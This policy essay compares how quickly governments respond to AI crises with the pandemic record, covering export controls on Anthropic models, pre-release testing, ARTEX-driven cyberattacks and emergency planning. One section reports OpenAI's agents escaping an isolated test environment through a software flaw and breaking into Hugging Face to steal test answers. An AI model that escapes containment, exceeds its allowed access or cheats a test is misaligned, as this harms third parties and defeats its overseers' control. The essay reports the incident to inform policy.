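Hogarth's first job was to hire people who understood the technology. DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report the science and technology department published on 7 September, claimed that the government's expertise in the most advanced AI had grown tenfold in 11 weeks, to more than 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October the figure was 150 years, and the taskforce had 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). Combined experience is an odd measure of progress, because 50 years could mean ten people with five years each, and hiring them is only the first step towards testing a model.

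On 2 November the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (later the AI Security Institute). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes four months of building a team before the launch. The launch came about six months after the first announcement, which is quick for a new public body but would be slow in an emergency. The Vaccine Taskforce had signed outline terms with Pfizer within four months, though ministers were then under far more pressure.

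Britain hired staff for the institute before it needed them, which is the main lesson of the pandemic record, but it did not give the institute emergency powers. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). British officials may therefore understand a dangerous model sooner than officials elsewhere but be unable to order its withdrawal.

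### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 9 June it launched a related model, Fable 5, for general use. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models.

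The department seems to have acted this fast by using a power it already had. A 2018 law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, and the department had often done so to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies this law as the most likely legal basis for the order and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

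The same shortcuts made the order hard to judge. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety controls. It said the jailbreaks in question were minor and affected other companies' models too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the order apparently followed a single report from Amazon, with no formal testing and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

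The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it took 18 days to deal with a real danger or 18 days for the government to correct a mistake. The FDA, by contrast, explained its reversal on hydroxychloroquine.

### Access before release

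On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Under it, companies would give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, about two months after the order and four months after the Mythos announcement, and declined to publish it.

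An informal request worked much faster. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that a president can now decide in secret which companies may release their products.

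Just Security points out that a mandatory licensing scheme would have needed an existing law to support it or a new one from Congress. Because passing a law takes far longer than sending a letter, officials in a hurry are likely to use whatever existing power is most readily available, even if Congress meant it for something else. Export controls can stop a company from serving foreign customers, but they are a clumsy way to make a model safer.

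### An incident that nobody had to report

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

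Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. The public learned of it quickly for a corporate accident, but OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, at least about two months before.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the hack had not met the threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk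 of catastrophe. They argue that nobody can know whether all these conditions hold before investigating, and that a report should start the investigation.

The emergency office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is reasonable to exclude a stolen password, but not models that escaped from a test and attacked another firm. OpenAI had the details of the incident but no clear duty to report them, whereas American laboratories in 2020 had to report every test result but often lacked the patient's details.

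The research groups METR and Redwood Research published independent findings in late August. OpenAI had limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, which did not trigger the law either, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

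### The autumn attacks

Of these events, the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks during autumn 2026 most resembled a pandemic, because the harm spread through many organisations at once. Much of it involved ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses and was built to help organisations test their own defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) and other reports give most of the dates.

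| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | ARTEX becomes publicly available |
| August | Criminals are using it, as the FBI later establishes |
| 8 October | ARTEX disappears from GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| 13 November | FBI issues a first alert about the tool |
| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes advice |
| Early December | CISA, the US cyber defence agency, publishes guidance |
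| 5 December | FBI warns the public about the whole class of tools |

The first FBI alert came between 74 and 104 days after the misuse began, depending on when in August it started. This delay fits the prediction that guidance would be slow. But the FBI may have recognised the August attacks only in hindsight, and agencies may have warned some victims privately before publishing anything. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

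Late advice also did less damage than it might have. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. Organisations that had followed the agency's older advice were already fairly well protected. Health agencies did not have this advantage with masks in early 2020.

Removing the tool from GitHub, its main source, did little to stop its spread. Researchers who searched internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

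### How well the predictions did

| Event | First signal | Response | Time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | 9 June, launch of Fable | 12 June, licence order | 3 days | Quick |
| British AI testing team | April 2023, taskforce announced | November 2023, permanent institute | About 6 months | Slow |
| Pre-release access | April, Mythos announced | Early August, framework finished | About 4 months | Slow |
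| Report of OpenAI's escaped agents | May, irregular activity | No report required by 10 August | Over 10 weeks | Slow |
| Alert about ARTEX | August, first known misuse | 13 November, FBI alert | 74 to 104 days | Slow |

All five fit, but the first depends on the starting date. If we count from the Mythos announcement in April, the Commerce Department took about two months, and the prediction fails. Fable's launch is the fairer starting date because the order covered a newly available model, but someone determined to defend the prediction would also choose that date. None of the events tested emergency payments.

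### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Suppose a company publishes a capable AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A few weeks later, outside researchers report that the model can break into software many hospitals use. The pandemic gives rough ranges for the four delays that would follow.

| Delay | Fast example | Slow example |
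|---|---|---|
| Recognition | South Korea met test makers about 14 days after the genome appeared | Britain took 62 days to see the scale of spread |
| Decision | FDA authorised the CDC's test in 1 day | England's second lockdown began 45 days after the advice |
| Delivery | First US stimulus payments took 14 days | Extra weeks of US unemployment benefit took 50 days |
| Correction | CDC replaced its faulty kits 18 days after reporting the fault | FDA took almost 3 months to withdraw hydroxychloroquine |

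The first three delays add up to 29 days in the fast case and 157 in the slow one before help reaches anyone. These are extremes from unrelated programmes, so the range is only a rough guide. Officials could shorten the wait by preparing the delivery while ministers were still deciding, as the vaccine regulators did with their reviews.

Recognizing the crisis would begin with a dispute over the findings. The developer might say that the researchers had used unrealistic conditions, or that other models could do the same. Officials would need their own experts to repeat the test, and would have to decide whether a laboratory demonstration justified action before any hospital had been attacked.

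The decision could then take a day if the government had suitable powers. The government could order the developer and the main hosting sites to remove the model, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France through a similar scenario. In the first half, criminals misused a model from a state-funded company, so ministers had some influence over it. The second half introduced an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, over which ministers had no such influence.

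Delivery would probably take longest. Hospitals need a repaired version of their software and someone to install it without interrupting patients' care. A software company can send a repair to every customer in an hour, but old systems may not accept it, and small hospitals may have nobody to test it first. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed. As with American unemployment offices, the weakness of old systems would show only when demand surged.

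Correcting mistakes would matter if a hurried repair stopped a hospital's equipment from working, or if the original warning was wrong. Lifting the controls on Fable took 18 days, as long as the CDC took to replace its kits. The coincidence is weak evidence, but two or three weeks seems a realistic minimum for an agency to admit and fix a public mistake.

Even the 29-day case would be far too slow for some attacks. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the NHS £92 million. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House (2026), reports that an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain name. If attacks build up over months, as they did in autumn 2026, 29 days would be soon enough to protect many of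 the targets.

### Reasons to expect a faster response

Only a few companies can build the most capable models. A government that wants to restrict one of these models may need to send only a single letter, whereas a lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people. Companies can also comply by changing software on their own computers. During the pandemic, the best-prepared factory took weeks to deliver aprons, while Anthropic announced the shutdown of its models on the day of the order.

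AI may help officials too. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 AI products for emergency managers in the United States. AI could sort thousands of incident reports or offers of help much faster than the staff who handled 25,000 offers of protective equipment in 2020. But a product is no use in a crisis unless an agency has already bought it, checked it and trained staff to use it. A badly checked tool could also repeat the same mistake in every case it handles.

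Defenders can also automate their first response. The FBI now recommends that systems isolate themselves automatically when they detect such an attack, while people still approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This removes the wait for a human decision but causes some false alarms. A false alarm that cuts off computers for an hour is harder to tolerate in an intensive care ward than in an office.

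Most of these advantages apply to models that companies keep on their own computers. Once the weights are public, a government faces an unknown number of users instead of a few firms, and only the automated defences still help.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

Any competent laboratory could check the virus's published genome. Evidence about a dangerous AI model is harder to share and easier to dispute. A model's abilities depend on its instructions, tools and safeguards, and the developer controls most of the information about them. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises had no trustworthy way to assess the risk themselves, so they had to rely on the company's account. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis instead of responding.

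Chatham House compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It attributes the relative success of the 2008 response to harm that hit all the major economies, a clear understanding of the cause, existing institutions and concentrated authority. It argues that international cooperation over COVID-19 failed partly because governments disputed the virus's origins and politicians attacked the experts. Three cases can't establish which factor mattered most, and critics still dispute whether the 2008 response succeeded. But an AI crisis could easily resemble the COVID-19 case, especially if a model built by a company in one country harmed hospitals in another.

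In an AI crisis, governments may also have nothing like a vaccine to buy. In 2020 one successful vaccine could end the worst of the emergency, but each software flaw needs its own repair, and a determined attacker can use the model to find another. Governments could still spend money before knowing whether it will be needed, for example by paying security firms to keep staff on call.

A response may also fail because one part is missing. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If each of those 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them were ready would be 28% (0.9^12). The researchers judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 once a crisis had begun. Governments did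 better on cyberattacks and biological threats, where existing agencies could supply more of what was needed.

These ratings are tentative. The small research team did the rating itself, scored each item at most twice, and calls the results illustrative. The ratings are still consistent with the pandemic record on the value of systems that already exist.

### Emergency planning for AI

Governments have known about this gap for some time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined what American officials would need to respond, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to add AI to their existing incident procedures. Almost ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a paper by two federal officials, was still "sketching the problem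 space", as its subtitle put it. The Future Society, a non-profit that advises on AI policy, says that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Britain has been slow to legislate even for ordinary cyber defence. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still going through the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The Strategist reports that China included AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and has guidelines that set out severity levels and four response phases. A written plan is not enough, as Britain's influenza stockpile showed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore rates countries on whether they have a plan, have practised it and have handled real incidents.

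Researchers disagree about how much to settle in advance. Officials in the European exercises wanted clear thresholds for when an incident becomes a national crisis, so that they would not waste the first days arguing. Mengesha and colleagues warn that governments can then argue just as long about whether an event has crossed the threshold. California's experience supports the warning, since a serious incident there fell below the existing threshold. A low threshold for reporting and a higher one for drastic action would avoid much of this problem, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary shutdown can.

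Some preparations do not depend on thresholds and cost almost nothing compared with a stockpile. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking beforehand that it has working contacts with AI companies, software suppliers and allied governments.
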